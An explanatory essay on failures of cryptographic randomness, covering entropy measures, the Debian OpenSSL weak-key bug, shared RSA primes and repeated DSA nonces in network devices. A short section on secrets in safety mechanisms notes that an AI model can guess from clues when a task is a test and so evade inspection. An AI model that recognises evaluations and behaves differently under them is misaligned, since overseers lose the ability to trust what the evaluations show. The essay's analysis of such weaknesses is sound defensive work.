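# What failures of cryptographic randomness teach about safety mechanisms that depend on secrets

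## What makes a number unpredictable, and to whom?

In cryptography, a random number is a value that an adversary has almost no chance of guessing. Computers constantly use these numbers to encrypt messages, sign software updates and connect privately to a bank. Even a strong cipher fails to protect a message if an attacker can guess the number used as its key. Several widely used systems have failed this way, including the Debian operating system, where a small code change made keys guessable. Safety mechanisms outside cryptography rely on unpredictability too. Customs officers open containers at random, tax offices don't announce whom they will audit, and developers of AI systems run tests they hope the systems won't recognise as tests.

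Making an unguessable number is hard. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), still the internet standards body's best-practice document on the subject, warns that a clever attacker may not search all the values a secret could take. It can be easier to reconstruct the conditions in which the computer made the secret and search the few values those conditions allow.

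### Keys, nonces, seeds and generators

A key is a secret value that lets its holder read a message or prove who wrote it. In symmetric encryption, both parties hold the same key. In public-key cryptography, keys come in pairs. The owner publishes one and keeps the other secret, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

A nonce is a value that a cryptographic operation uses once. Some nonces can be public, but others need as much protection as the key itself. Eastlake and colleagues contrast two ways of signing documents. RSA, in its plain form, needs random numbers only when someone creates a key pair. The Digital Signature Algorithm needs a good new one for every signature, and the reason is a little algebra. Each signature satisfies

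s = k⁻¹(h + x·r) mod q

where r and s make up the signature, h is a digest of the message and q is a public constant. That leaves two unknowns, the private key x and the nonce k. Anyone who can predict k has one equation in one unknown, and can solve it for the private key.

All these numbers start from an entropy source, a physical or system process that produces unpredictable bits. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) gives a toy example: the gap between two keystrokes, timed in milliseconds, yields a 0 or a 1 depending on whether the number is even. Real operating systems pool keyboard and mouse timings, thermal noise and fan noise, according to *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026).

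Physical noise arrives too slowly for most purposes, so computers use a small amount of it to start a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG). A PRNG is an algorithm that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting value, called the seed. Two copies of the same generator with the same seed produce the same sequence. This is useful to a scientist who wants to rerun a simulation, but it also means that two strangers who generate private keys from the same seed can end up with the same key, which is then no longer private.

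A cryptographically secure generator has to meet a stricter demand. Nobody who lacks the seed and the generator's internal state (the values it holds in memory between outputs) should be able to tell its output from true randomness with any feasible amount of computing. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put numbers on this. Give an adversary a string that comes either from the generator or from an ideal random source, and allow 2^w computations, typically guesses at the internal state. If the generator has a security strength of s bits, where s is at least w, the adversary should name the right source with a probability no better than

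1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε

where ε is at most 2^−32. For a 128-bit generator and an adversary who can manage 2^96 computations (about 8 × 10^28), that beats a coin flip by roughly one part in three billion.

A generator's output is unpredictable in a weaker sense than the noise is. Someone who sees how a pair of dice landed learns nothing about the next roll, as Barker and colleagues put it, and no amount of computing power helps. But anyone who gets hold of a generator's internal state can calculate every later output until the generator takes in enough fresh entropy.

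### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about a value. It comes in several versions, and cryptographers prefer a pessimistic one, min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest value:

min-entropy = −log2(probability of the likeliest value)

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of min-entropy, and a roll of a fair die has about 2.6. A string of 128 fair coin tosses has 128 bits, because each string has the same probability, 2^−128. With m bits of min-entropy, the best first guess succeeds with probability 2^−m, which is why NIST's *min-entropy* glossary entry describes it as a worst-case measure.

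Bias quickly reduces unpredictability. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe tossing a coin 128 times when it lands heads three times in four. The likeliest result is all heads, with a probability of (3/4)^128, so the string has only about 53 bits of min-entropy. Claude Shannon's more familiar measure, which averages over all possible strings, gives about 104 bits for the same coin.

The gap between the two measures can be much larger than that. Eastlake and colleagues imagine a faulty generator that outputs zero half the time and an evenly random 128-bit key otherwise. Its keys have about 64 bits of entropy by Shannon's measure but only 1 bit of min-entropy, because an attacker who tries zero breaks half of them at the first attempt.

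### A 128-bit key with 32 bits in it

A generator cannot add entropy to its seed. Each seed produces one key, so there cannot be more possible keys than seeds, however long the key or elaborate the calculation.

Suppose a program computes a 128-bit key from a 32-bit seed. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message can search the possible seeds instead of all the 128-bit keys. The attacker runs the same generator with seed 0, tries the resulting key on the message, and moves on to seed 1 if the result is gibberish. There are 2^32 seeds, about 4.3 billion, so at a million guesses a second the whole search takes about 72 minutes. On average, the attacker finds the right key halfway through.

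A true 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. At the same speed, the search would take about 10^25 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the first search in about four seconds, but the second would still take about 10^22 years, so better hardware doesn't make it practical. Both keys are 128 bits long, and nobody could tell them apart by looking.

This is easy to get wrong in practice because the seed may lie several steps before the key. A diagram in *How not to generate random numbers* (Heninger, 2015) shows the usual route. The operating system's pool of entropy feeds a generator inside the application, which produces the keys. If the pool is nearly empty when the application draws on it, every later step can work perfectly and the key will still be guessable.

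These failures are a bit frustrating because a good generator needs so little true randomness that a person could supply it by tossing a coin repeatedly. Eastlake and colleagues estimate that a few hundred random bits, at start-up or once a day, are enough to seed one.

### The same string, three observers

Randomness is a property of the source that produced a number rather than of the number itself, unlike being even. Barker and colleagues treat entropy as a property of a probability distribution, like a mean or a variance, and regard talk of a particular string "having" so many bits of entropy as a slight abuse of language. Different people can know different amounts about the source of the same string.

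The entropy of a string depends on what the observer knows about it. Suppose a clerk tosses a fair coin 128 times, writes down the results and locks the paper in a drawer. The string has 128 bits of entropy to a burglar who has never seen the paper, and none to the clerk. To a colleague who glimpsed the first 96 results, the same string has 32 bits. If the colleague can check a million guesses per second, they can find the whole string within about 72 minutes.

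A claim that a value is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies an observer. NIST's guidance does this with a conceptual security boundary around the entropy source. Engineers assess the source on the assumption that all observers, including adversaries, are outside the boundary. A source assessed at five bits of entropy per output may offer no protection against someone inside. The guidance also defines an adversary as someone who aims to "determine, guess, or influence" the output. Influence matters because an adversary who can set some of the random bits knows their values without observing them.

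### Why statistical tests cannot settle the question

A statistical test checks whether a string has properties that random strings usually have, such as about as many ones as zeros, runs of repeated bits of the expected lengths, and no obvious periodic structure. The best-known collection is a suite of 15 tests that Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) published for NIST. Each test takes a sequence, typically a million bits long, and returns a pass or a fail.

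No test of this type, however sophisticated, can determine who else has a copy of the string, because its only input is the string, which doesn't contain that information. If the clerk's coin tosses pass, they pass whether the paper is in the drawer or on the front page of a newspaper.

Passing statistical tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a number to be unpredictable. Eastlake and colleagues point out that encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a fixed, known key gives output with excellent statistics that anyone with the key can reproduce. Die rolls stored as text characters are unpredictable, but they do badly on statistical tests because most of the bits in each character never change.

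In *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen examined the sample generators described in NIST's own test suite and found that they pass the tests, but none is fit for modern cryptography. One outputs 1 if the previous bit differs from the bit 127 places back, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has seen 127 consecutive bits can work out every bit before and after them. Saarinen adds that standard ciphers and hash functions pass the tests even without a secret seed.

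NIST had already acknowledged in the suite's abstract that statistical testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the attempt to break a design by studying how it works. Many people still reported a pass as evidence of security. Saarinen wanted the document withdrawn as "actively harmful". NIST (2022) decided to revise it instead, in particular to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. The tests are useful for catching breakdowns, but a pass is much less informative than a failure. A source stuck on zero will fail, for example, and designers build simple health checks into generators to catch such faults.

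### Put the secrecy in the key

If looking at the output can't establish that a number is secret, designers need to know exactly what an adversary must not learn, and to keep that list short. The classic rule for this is Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. It was one of six requirements for military ciphers that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

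The argument for the principle is practical, because designs leak. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering among the ways an enemy can obtain a cipher system. A leaked design affects everyone who uses it, and replacing it may take years. A key is a few bytes long, so its owner can replace it in seconds, and one stolen key need not expose anyone else's messages. Designers who follow the principle assume that the adversary already has a copy of the design, but they don't have to publish it.

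Saarinen notes that random number generators are no exception. In the 32-bit example, the attacker ran the same generator as the victim, but hiding which generator the victim used would have added little protection. Even a thousand candidates, a generous estimate, would add only about ten bits, and the search would take 50 days instead of 72 minutes. With a thousand rented computers, it would take 72 minutes again.

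### Three jobs for a secret

Safety mechanisms use secrets for at least three purposes, and the arithmetic of keys applies fully only to the first.

A key authenticates or hides something. In AI oversight, it might protect a monitor's log. A key needs a lot of entropy because an attacker can often test guesses privately, millions of times a second. It also has to stay secret for as long as anyone relies on it, but it is easy to replace.

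A random choice of what to inspect needs far less unpredictability than a cryptographic key. If a customs officer opens one container in twenty, the choice holds only about 4.3 bits. That is far too few for a key, but a smuggler gets only one attempt and cannot rehearse it. The choice also needs to stay secret only until the smuggler has finished packing. Audit sampling, where a reviewer checks a randomly chosen part of an AI system's work, has the same structure.

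Min-entropy is also the wrong measure here, or at least an incomplete one, because it depends only on the most likely choice, and the smuggler is looking for the container least likely to be inspected. If the officer picks evenly among twenty containers, each carries a 5% risk. If the officer opens the first container half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nineteen, a smuggler who knows the habit uses one of the nineteen and faces a risk of about 2.6%. If the smuggler can predict the choice with certainty, the inspections offer no deterrent, even though they go ahead on schedule and the paperwork looks fine.

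Another kind of secret is a fact withheld from the inspected party, such as the identity of a restaurant critic, or whether an AI model's current task is a test. Often it is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so it has at most one bit of entropy, and usually no one drew it from a random source. The inspected party doesn't need to search for it, because it can be guessed from clues such as a diner who takes notes or a task that seems a little too neat. Steganography, which hides the existence of a message, has the same weakness, and *Invitation to Cybersecurity* classes it as a direct violation of Kerckhoffs's principle. A withheld fact is also the hardest of these secrets to replace. Once a restaurant has learned to recognise the critic, the newspaper has to send somebody else.

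## How did a small code change make Debian's keys guessable?

Between September 2006 and May 2008, computers running Debian made keys that looked ordinary but came from a list short enough for an attacker to compile in advance. Debian is a free operating system based on Linux, and other systems, including Ubuntu, build on it. A Debian developer had caused the fault by removing a line from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, to stop some distracting warnings.

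### The warnings and the question

The warnings came from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors, such as reading memory that the program has not yet written to. That memory holds whatever was there before. OpenSSL read it on purpose. Its developers mixed the leftover data into the random number generator along with better sources of randomness, because they thought it might add some unpredictability and couldn't do any harm. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, calls this mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking". It also meant that people who used Valgrind on programs containing OpenSSL had to find real mistakes among many irrelevant warnings.

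Richard Kettlewell reported the problem to Debian on 19 April 2006, according to the bug notice Debian's *marked as done (valgrind-clean the RNG)* (2006). Cox notes that the report already contained a correct fix. But the warnings arose in several situations, so the package's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, looked for a common cause. They all led to one instruction, which appeared twice in the same file:

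`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

On 1 May, Roeckx asked the OpenSSL developers' mailing list about removing both copies. He admitted he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", the random number generator. He thought it might receive less entropy, but he wasn't sure how much entropy uninitialised memory had. Someone with an OpenSSL address replied: "Not much. If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person also favoured the change.

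Roeckx made the change within days, and Debian closed the bug report on 14 May, but nothing had changed for users. Kinkhorst's *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1* (2008) explains that Roeckx's edit had created a separate copy of the file, and the released software still used the original. Roeckx corrected this on 17 September. The Debian changelog for that day marks the release as low urgency and lists the moved file, "really fixing" the bug, alongside a new manual page and a Lithuanian translation. The faulty code reached Debian 4.0 in April 2007 and, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2008-0166* (2008), Ubuntu 7.04, 7.10 and 8.04.

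### What the removed line did

OpenSSL's generator computes its output from a pool of data. The function RAND_add puts new data into the pool, and RAND_bytes draws random bytes out. The instruction Roeckx asked about mixes the contents of a block of memory into the pool, and it appeared once in each function.

In RAND_bytes, the block was the space where the calling program wanted its random bytes delivered. It held only leftover data, so removing that copy of the line was harmless, and OpenSSL already had a setting that disabled it for people using tools like Valgrind. In RAND_add, the block held whatever the caller was contributing, including the unpredictable bytes that OpenSSL had fetched from the operating system. Part of it was sometimes leftover memory, which caused the warnings, but the same line also added the real entropy.

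The reply on the mailing list was therefore correct about uninitialised memory but disastrous as advice about the code. The mistake was easy to make. Hudson, who had handled security reports for a commercial cryptography company, admitted in *The actual change* (2008) to missing the difference between the two lines when first reading the patch, even though Debian had by then announced that something was badly wrong.

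After the change, OpenSSL still collected good random bytes but discarded them. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that RAND_add continued to mix the length of each contribution into the pool, but not the contribution itself. The pool started as all zeros. The sequence of later calls depended mostly on which program was running, and an attacker could run the same program.

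That left the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. OpenSSL mixed it in whenever a program drew random bytes, so that if the program split into two copies with the same pool, they would not produce the same "random" values. It was not meant to be a serious source of entropy.

Two precautions in OpenSSL helped hide the fault. The library estimates the entropy in its pool and does not produce random bytes if the estimate is too low. RAND_add kept raising the estimate after it had stopped adding anything to the pool, so the check never blocked output. OpenSSL also mixed in the process ID, which gave the keys some variety. Cox suspects that someone would have noticed long before the stable release if every Debian computer had produced the same key.

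### How many keys were left

Process numbers on Linux then ran from 1 to 32,767. For a given type and length of key, each number led to one stream of random bytes and so to one key. The streams also depended on the kind of computer, because OpenSSL mixed in the process number exactly as the processor stored it. The Debian Wiki counts three common layouts, which gives

3 × (2^15 − 1) = 3 × 32,767 = 98,301

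possible streams, or about 16.6 bits of entropy. An attacker who knew the kind of computer faced only 15 bits.

Yilek and colleagues counted more keys, 294,912 for each key length. They included process number 0 and tripled the total because OpenSSL's behaviour varied with its version and with whether the user had a file named .rnd, which programs use to save randomness for later. With the bug, the key depended on whether this file existed but not on its contents.

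The search is tiny by either count. The 32-bit seed discussed earlier took 72 minutes to search at a million guesses a second, and at that speed 98,301 guesses take a tenth of a second. Generating a key pair takes longer than each of these guesses, but an attacker had to generate the whole collection only once, which Yilek and colleagues estimate took hours to days. The attacker could then look up a server's public key in the list and read off the matching private key. Because the list was short, Debian could also distribute fingerprints of the weak keys and have servers refuse them.

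Even 15 bits sometimes overstated how random the keys were. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug*, Ryan Finnie (2024), a web hosting administrator, describes setting up virtual servers with a script in 2007. More than half of those running the new Debian release had the same key. Each had started from the same minimal system and run the same few programs before making its key, so the process number was usually the same. An attacker who knew the routine could guess the most likely key and be right more than half the time, which means those keys had less than 1 bit of min-entropy. Web servers' keys were more varied. Yilek and colleagues could recover the process number behind each weak key they found, and low numbers were only slightly more common.

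### Twenty months of normal-looking output

Finnie couldn't work out why the keys matched. The problem didn't recur on new test servers, because checking the system first or editing the script meant running extra programs, which changed the process number and therefore the key. Finnie replaced the duplicates and moved on. The new keys presumably came from the same broken generator, which would make them just as guessable even though they no longer matched each other.

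In early May 2008, the code-hosting service GitHub found that some users could open other people's repositories. Matt Palmer, an engineer at its hosting company, was the obvious suspect because he had recently modified GitHub's login software. Palmer's *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) recounts the discovery of two strangers with the same key, then of a second pair sharing a different one. The only thing the users seemed to have in common was that they ran Debian or Ubuntu.

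Luciano Bello had meanwhile found the cause. He was a security researcher in Buenos Aires and a Debian developer, according to the Chaos Communication Congress programme. In a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article, Bello says he made the discovery by accident, when a project needed many prime numbers and some of them kept recurring.

All three episodes began with duplicates. Nobody discovered the bug by examining a single key or stream of output, and it's hard to see how they could have. Cox writes that the generator would have passed any randomness test that looked at one running program. The bytes still came from a good hash function, and only the starting point was predictable. A reviewer who ran the program and inspected its output would have found nothing wrong, and the same is true of code that an AI system writes to draw random numbers.

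Comparing keys from different machines would have worked much better. If all 32,767 keys are equally likely, a collection of 214 has a better than even chance of containing two identical keys. As in the birthday problem, so few are enough because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of keys. Researchers later used such comparisons to find shared keys on embedded devices.

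### Who was supposed to check?

Debian published the advisory and a repaired package on 13 May 2008. The same day, Laurie (2008), a member of the OpenSSL team, blamed Debian in *The perils of security tools* for changing the code locally, and gave the rule "never fix a bug you don't understand". If Debian had offered the change to OpenSSL, Laurie wrote, the team would have "fallen about laughing" and then explained why it was a terrible idea.

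The rule is sensible, but Roeckx had said openly that he didn't understand the effect and had asked the people who should understand it. Klimov (2008), in *Re: The perils of security tools*, pointed to the 2006 exchange and guessed that nobody at OpenSSL had bothered to check which code Roeckx meant. Cox agrees, and adds that the question didn't name the two functions and that naming them might have alerted someone.

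The two sides may have been discussing different things. One of Cox's readers pointed out that "if it helps with debugging" could refer to a temporary change on a developer's own computer, and Cox conceded the point. Roeckx could reasonably believe that experts had approved the change, even if they had reasonably assumed that nobody was about to release it to the public. Cox blamed the process rather than anyone's intelligence, which seems fair. A short email conversation took the place of a code review, and the two sides never looked at the finished patch together.

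### Good keys that became unsafe

The advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) told users to replace every key that the faulty versions had generated. It also told them to treat any Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) key as compromised if they had ever used it for signing on an affected machine, even if they had made it elsewhere.

Anyone who can predict the nonce in a DSA signature can calculate the private key, and on an affected machine the nonce came from the broken generator. An attacker who had a signature and the signed message could try the likely nonces, calculate the private key for each, and check it against the public key. One login from a Debian laptop might expose a key that its owner had made properly on another system. RSA keys did not have this problem because RSA signing doesn't use a nonce.

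Weak keys also spread to computers that had never run Debian. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) describes the usual route. A user made a key pair on a Debian machine and copied the public key to a server elsewhere. That server then accepted logins from anyone who could guess the private key, even if its own software had no flaws. Debian suspended key-based logins on its project machines and reset every password, in case someone had captured passwords from connections that weak keys were supposed to protect.

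### Replacing the keys

Installing the repaired package took minutes but did not fix keys that already existed. Someone had to find each of those keys, generate a replacement and distribute it. For a website, that usually meant getting a new certificate, which is a certificate authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular site.

Yilek and colleagues measured how long servers took to replace their weak keys. They listed 59,100 secure web servers that people at the University of California, San Diego had visited, and contacted them daily starting four days after the advisory. Of the 51,838 that answered at some point, 751 had weak keys. After 173 days, 507 of those had switched to sound keys, 206 still had weak ones and 38 had stopped responding.

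Earlier studies of ordinary security holes had found that administrators fixed about half of the affected machines within 10 to 20 days and then largely stopped. With the weak Debian keys, they kept replacing certificates slowly for months. Some of these replacements were probably routine renewals, since 34% of all the servers in the survey changed their certificates during the period. In 34 cases the new certificate was also weak, and in 24 of these a certificate authority had certified the same weak key again. Another 22 servers started with sound certificates and later switched to compromised ones.

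Yilek and colleagues suggest that delay may have been rational for some administrators, because replacing their keys had limited benefits. An attacker who had the old private key could still impersonate the site with its old certificate, as most browsers didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. A new key also couldn't protect past traffic, because in the most common type of connection at the time, anyone who had recorded the encrypted data could read it with the old private key.

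Some of the keys were still in use long after the study ended. *Random number generation done wrong*, a set of slides by Heninger (2017), cites a 2013 survey that found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 servers for SSH, the standard system for remote logins. That was 0.34% of the servers using RSA keys.

Sixteen years after the advisory, Böck (2024) checked keys for DKIM in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*. DKIM lets mail servers sign outgoing messages so that recipients can verify the sender's domain. Of 355,055 RSA records from popular domains, 855 contained weak keys. There were far fewer separate oversights than that, because the records contained only 22 distinct weak keys and 777 of them shared one. Most of those 777 pointed to a single company, Cakemail. But the affected domains included those of Cisco, Oracle and the password manager 1Password, and anyone could have sent correctly signed email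 in their names. Böck suspects that the weak keys were a result of timing, because the DKIM standard appeared in 2007, while the bug was still present, and doesn't require anyone to change keys.

The Czech email provider Seznam initially rejected Böck's report because it wasn't actively using the weak key. But receiving servers accept a signature that matches any key the domain still publishes, so an attacker could use the key even after its owner had stopped.

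## Why did unrelated devices end up with the same keys?

In 2011 and 2012, researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Michigan compared keys from across the public internet and found problems well beyond Debian. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) report that they calculated the private keys of about 64,000 hosts that used TLS, the system that encrypts web connections, and 108,000 that used SSH. They needed only the public keys and signatures that each host gives to anyone who connects.

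Nearly all the affected hosts that researchers could identify were routers, firewalls, server management cards and similar equipment. These devices came from 54 manufacturers, so one company's mistake could not explain the problem.

### Asking every address for its key

In October 2011, the researchers used 25 rented servers to try every public IPv4 address on the internet. About 12.8 million hosts completed a TLS connection, supplying 5.8 million distinct certificates. An SSH scan in early 2012 reached 10.2 million hosts.

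More than 60% of the hosts in each scan shared a key with another host. Much of this sharing was harmless. A hosting company may use one key at thousands of addresses, and Google used one for several of its domains. Other devices had a default key that the manufacturer had installed. At least 5.23% of TLS hosts had one, including 90,779 consumer routers of a single model. Default keys are a bad idea because anyone who takes one router apart may find the private key for every router of that model, but they aren't caused by a faulty random number generator.

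On some other models, a few keys appeared repeatedly, followed by a long tail of rarer ones, as if the devices were generating their own keys from a small number of starting points. Heninger and colleagues concluded that 0.75% of TLS certificates shared keys because of insufficient entropy, and suspected that another 1.70% came from the same faulty products. For SSH, they usually couldn't tell these keys from factory defaults, and the two causes together affected 9.60% of hosts.

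### Two keys with one prime in common

Keys that looked different could also be unsafe. An RSA public key contains a large number, the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. In 2012, nobody had publicly found the primes of a well-made 1,024-bit modulus. But computing the greatest common divisor (the largest number that divides both) of two such moduli took about 15 microseconds.

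Suppose two routers publish the moduli 11413 and 12827. Euclid's ancient method divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps dividing by the remainder:

12827 = 1 × 11413 + 1414

11413 = 8 × 1414 + 101

1414 = 14 × 101 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 101, which divides both numbers. Simple division gives the other primes:

11413 = 101 × 113

12827 = 101 × 127

The private exponent d is the number for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), where e is the public exponent. If both routers use e = 11, their private exponents are 5091 and 2291. At realistic key lengths, either key might have been safe alone, but each exposes the other. The attacker doesn't need to know who made the routers or how they generate keys.

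Heninger and colleagues had about 11.2 million distinct moduli, including some from an older public collection. That makes about 6 × 10^13 pairs, which would have taken 30 years to check one at a time. They used a method by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that compares each modulus with the product of all the others. Let P be the product of every modulus in the collection, and M the product of all except N. Since P = N × M,

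(P mod N²) / N = M mod N

and the greatest common divisor of this result and N is the same as that of M and N. If it is greater than 1, N shares a prime with at least one other key. Organising the multiplications and divisions as a tree makes the method fast enough for millions of keys. The calculation took 1.3 hours on a rented 16-core machine and cost about $5.

The researchers obtained the RSA private keys of 0.50% of TLS hosts and 0.03% of SSH hosts. The largest group was Juniper network security devices. The researchers factored the keys of 27% of the Juniper devices they identified, and more than half of those keys shared a single prime. The 576 IBM server management cards used only nine primes among them, and each key multiplied two of the nine, so only 36 keys were possible.

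Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues (2012) published similar results first, in *Ron was wrong, Whit is right*. They found that two in every thousand RSA moduli they had collected offered no security, and concluded that RSA was "significantly riskier" than DSA. Heninger and colleagues disagreed, because they had compromised more SSH hosts through DSA than through RSA, and they blamed the devices' software. Their diagnosis seems better, since switching algorithms would not have given a router more entropy.

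### The boot-time entropy hole

A desktop computer usually saves some random data when it shuts down, to use at the next start. A new router has no saved data because it has never run before. It has no keyboard or mouse to supply entropy, and often no disk to supply it through variations in timing. Its clock may start from the same preset time as every other router's. Yet many of these devices generate their permanent keys automatically during this first start.

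Linux offered programs two sources of random bytes. One, /dev/random, made a program wait until the system estimated that it had enough entropy. The other, /dev/urandom, returned bytes immediately, even if the system had collected no entropy. Developers tended to avoid /dev/random because it was so conservative that programs could hang unnecessarily, and on a small device the wait might never end. A comment in the code of Dropbear, a lightweight SSH program, describes /dev/random as "too much hassle".

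To test the effect, Heninger and colleagues took a desktop PC, disabled the entropy sources that a small device might lack, and started it 1,000 times. Each time, they read 32 bytes from /dev/urandom at the point where an SSH server would normally start. The generator produced the same stream every time. Only the position in the stream varied, because other programs had sometimes taken bytes first. There were 27 different results, and the most common appeared in 23.7% of the starts. A value that should have had 256 bits of min-entropy therefore had about

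−log2(0.237) = 2.1 bits

Linux did not pass any fresh entropy to /dev/urandom until it had collected an estimated 192 bits. That took 66 seconds on the test machine, and the SSH server had seeded its own generator well before then. Heninger and colleagues call this window the boot-time entropy hole. It can't explain every weak key, because they also found some on FreeBSD and Windows systems.

### Why only one prime matched

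Heninger and colleagues suspected that OpenSSL's method of generating keys explained why many keys shared only one prime, although devices that start from the same seed might be expected to make identical keys. OpenSSL searched for one prime, p, and then the other, q, by testing many random candidates. Each time it drew random data, it also mixed in the current time in whole seconds.

Suppose two routers begin with the same random data and the same clock time, but one runs slightly faster. If both finish before the clock reaches the next second, their keys are identical. If the second changes while they are searching for p, their keys share neither prime. But if it changes during the search for q, they already have the same p and will probably find different values of q. The researchers generated 14 million keys with a controlled clock, and factorable keys appeared at the start times this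 explanation predicts. Slower simulated machines produced them over a wider range of start times.

The small amount of extra randomness made the keys easier to attack. When two keys share only one prime, an attacker can compute both private keys from the public keys alone, whereas exploiting two identical keys requires getting the private key out of one of the devices.

### Signatures that used the same nonce

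A DSA key can fail long after the device has made it. The Debian bug exposed DSA keys by making nonces predictable, but a nonce can also give away the private key simply by occurring twice. Suppose a device signs two different messages with the same private key x and nonce k. With the symbols used earlier for DSA signatures,

k·s₁ = h₁ + x·r (mod q)

k·s₂ = h₂ + x·r (mod q)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key and gives the nonce:

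k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) (mod q)

The attacker can then solve either equation for x. Repeated nonces are easy to spot because they produce the same r.

Heninger and colleagues collected 9.1 million signatures from SSH hosts, and only 4,365 had a repeated r value. These signatures yielded 281 private keys. Because many devices shared those keys, the researchers compromised 105,728 hosts, or 1.03% of the SSH hosts in the survey. About 90% of the repeats came from different hosts with the same key. Two hosts running Dropbear were generating the same sequence of nonces. The researchers could move one ahead by connecting to it several times, then make the other catch up by connecting to it the same number of times. An hour later, the two were still synchronized.

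### What manufacturers and owners did

The researchers began notifying manufacturers in February 2012. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) reports that of 37 companies warned about RSA keys, about half acknowledged the warning and five published a security advisory. Hastings and colleagues examined scans from July 2010 to May 2016 containing 81 million distinct RSA keys, and could factor 313,330 of them.

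The number of vulnerable hosts rose after the disclosure. Some companies apparently kept shipping vulnerable products for years, even after acknowledging the problem, and other products became vulnerable for the first time. Hastings and colleagues found almost no sign that owners had installed fixes. The administrators in the Debian study, by contrast, replaced about two-thirds of their weak keys within six months. A router's owner depends on the manufacturer for an update and may never think to look for one.

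The largest drop in weak keys came after Heartbleed, a different flaw in OpenSSL, was disclosed in April 2014. Some owners may have updated their devices, but many devices seem to have gone offline instead. At least one product reportedly stopped responding when people scanned it for Heartbleed.

Most of the weak keys protected login pages on low-value equipment, and very few belonged to certificates that browsers trusted. Still, 74% of the 61,240 vulnerable devices in the April 2016 scan supported only connections that an eavesdropper with the private key could decrypt, which might expose the administrator's password.

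Linux's developers responded faster. They patched the generator in July 2012 and two years later added getrandom(), a function that makes programs wait until the generator has a proper seed. After that, it returns random data without delay. Heninger and colleagues had recommended this design in their original paper.

### One key each from many devices

Cisco was one of the companies warned in 2012. Its engineers later ran the comparison on a larger scale, as Chi, Enright and McGrew (2023) describe in *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates*. The engineers checked about 226 million certificates, most of which Cisco had issued to its own devices during manufacture. Millions of devices had duplicate or factorable keys, and the engineers found three new vulnerabilities in products that Cisco still supported.

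Chi and colleagues warn that having a new phone generate 10,000 keys and comparing them won't reveal a shortage of entropy at start-up. Only the first key is made during the shortage. The phone has collected more entropy by the time it makes the others, so all the keys differ. The first key also looks normal on its own. To detect the problem, an engineer needs to compare the first keys from many phones.

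The number of duplicate keys also gives a rough estimate of how much entropy the devices had. If 100 devices produce only 95 distinct keys, about five of the 4,950 possible pairs match. When each device is equally likely to pick any of n keys, a pair matches with probability 1/n, so five matches suggest roughly 1,000 possible keys. Chi and colleagues' more exact calculation gives 957, or just under 10 bits. The same kind of comparison could test whether other choices are independent, including those made by copies of one AI model.

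Low entropy at start-up caused only some of the key failures at Cisco. Others arose from the way manufacturing processes fitted together, even though each part could work correctly on its own. One model of office phone had duplicate keys, so an attacker who extracted the key from one phone and intercepted another phone's connection could make and receive calls as the second phone's owner. Higher-end products that used Cisco's approved hardware source of entropy had none of these weaknesses.

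### Are devices still making weak keys?

Shared primes were still common in 2019, when *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* reported at least 435,000 weak certificates, or 1 in 172 of those examined. More recent surveys have found far fewer. *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* (Lenski, 2025) found no shared large primes among about 11.5 million RSA keys collected in 2024, apart from those in leftover Debian keys. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) examined the keys developers use to log in to sites such as GitHub. It found 56 otherwise sound keys that shared a prime with another key in June 2023, and none among about 10.4 million RSA keys in January 2025.

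These results are encouraging, but both samples contain many keys from websites or developers, while the 2012 failures were mostly in routers and similar equipment. The results are therefore weaker evidence about devices that nobody has updated in years. The problem has also appeared in public certificates. Raddum and Våge compared 159 million RSA keys from public certificate logs and could factor only eight, all from one certificate authority. A closer look at more than 700,000 of that authority's keys turned up 355 that could be factored.

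In a much larger study, Google ran short cryptographic tests on about 600 million Android devices between March and May 2024 (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026, *DROIDCCT*). Only 94 of 505 million RSA keys were weak, and Google attributed those to a flaw it had already fixed. Google also pooled random values from phones of the same model and found poor random number generators on several chipsets. In one case, the bias became clear after about 12 kilobytes of output, far more than a single key or signature contains.

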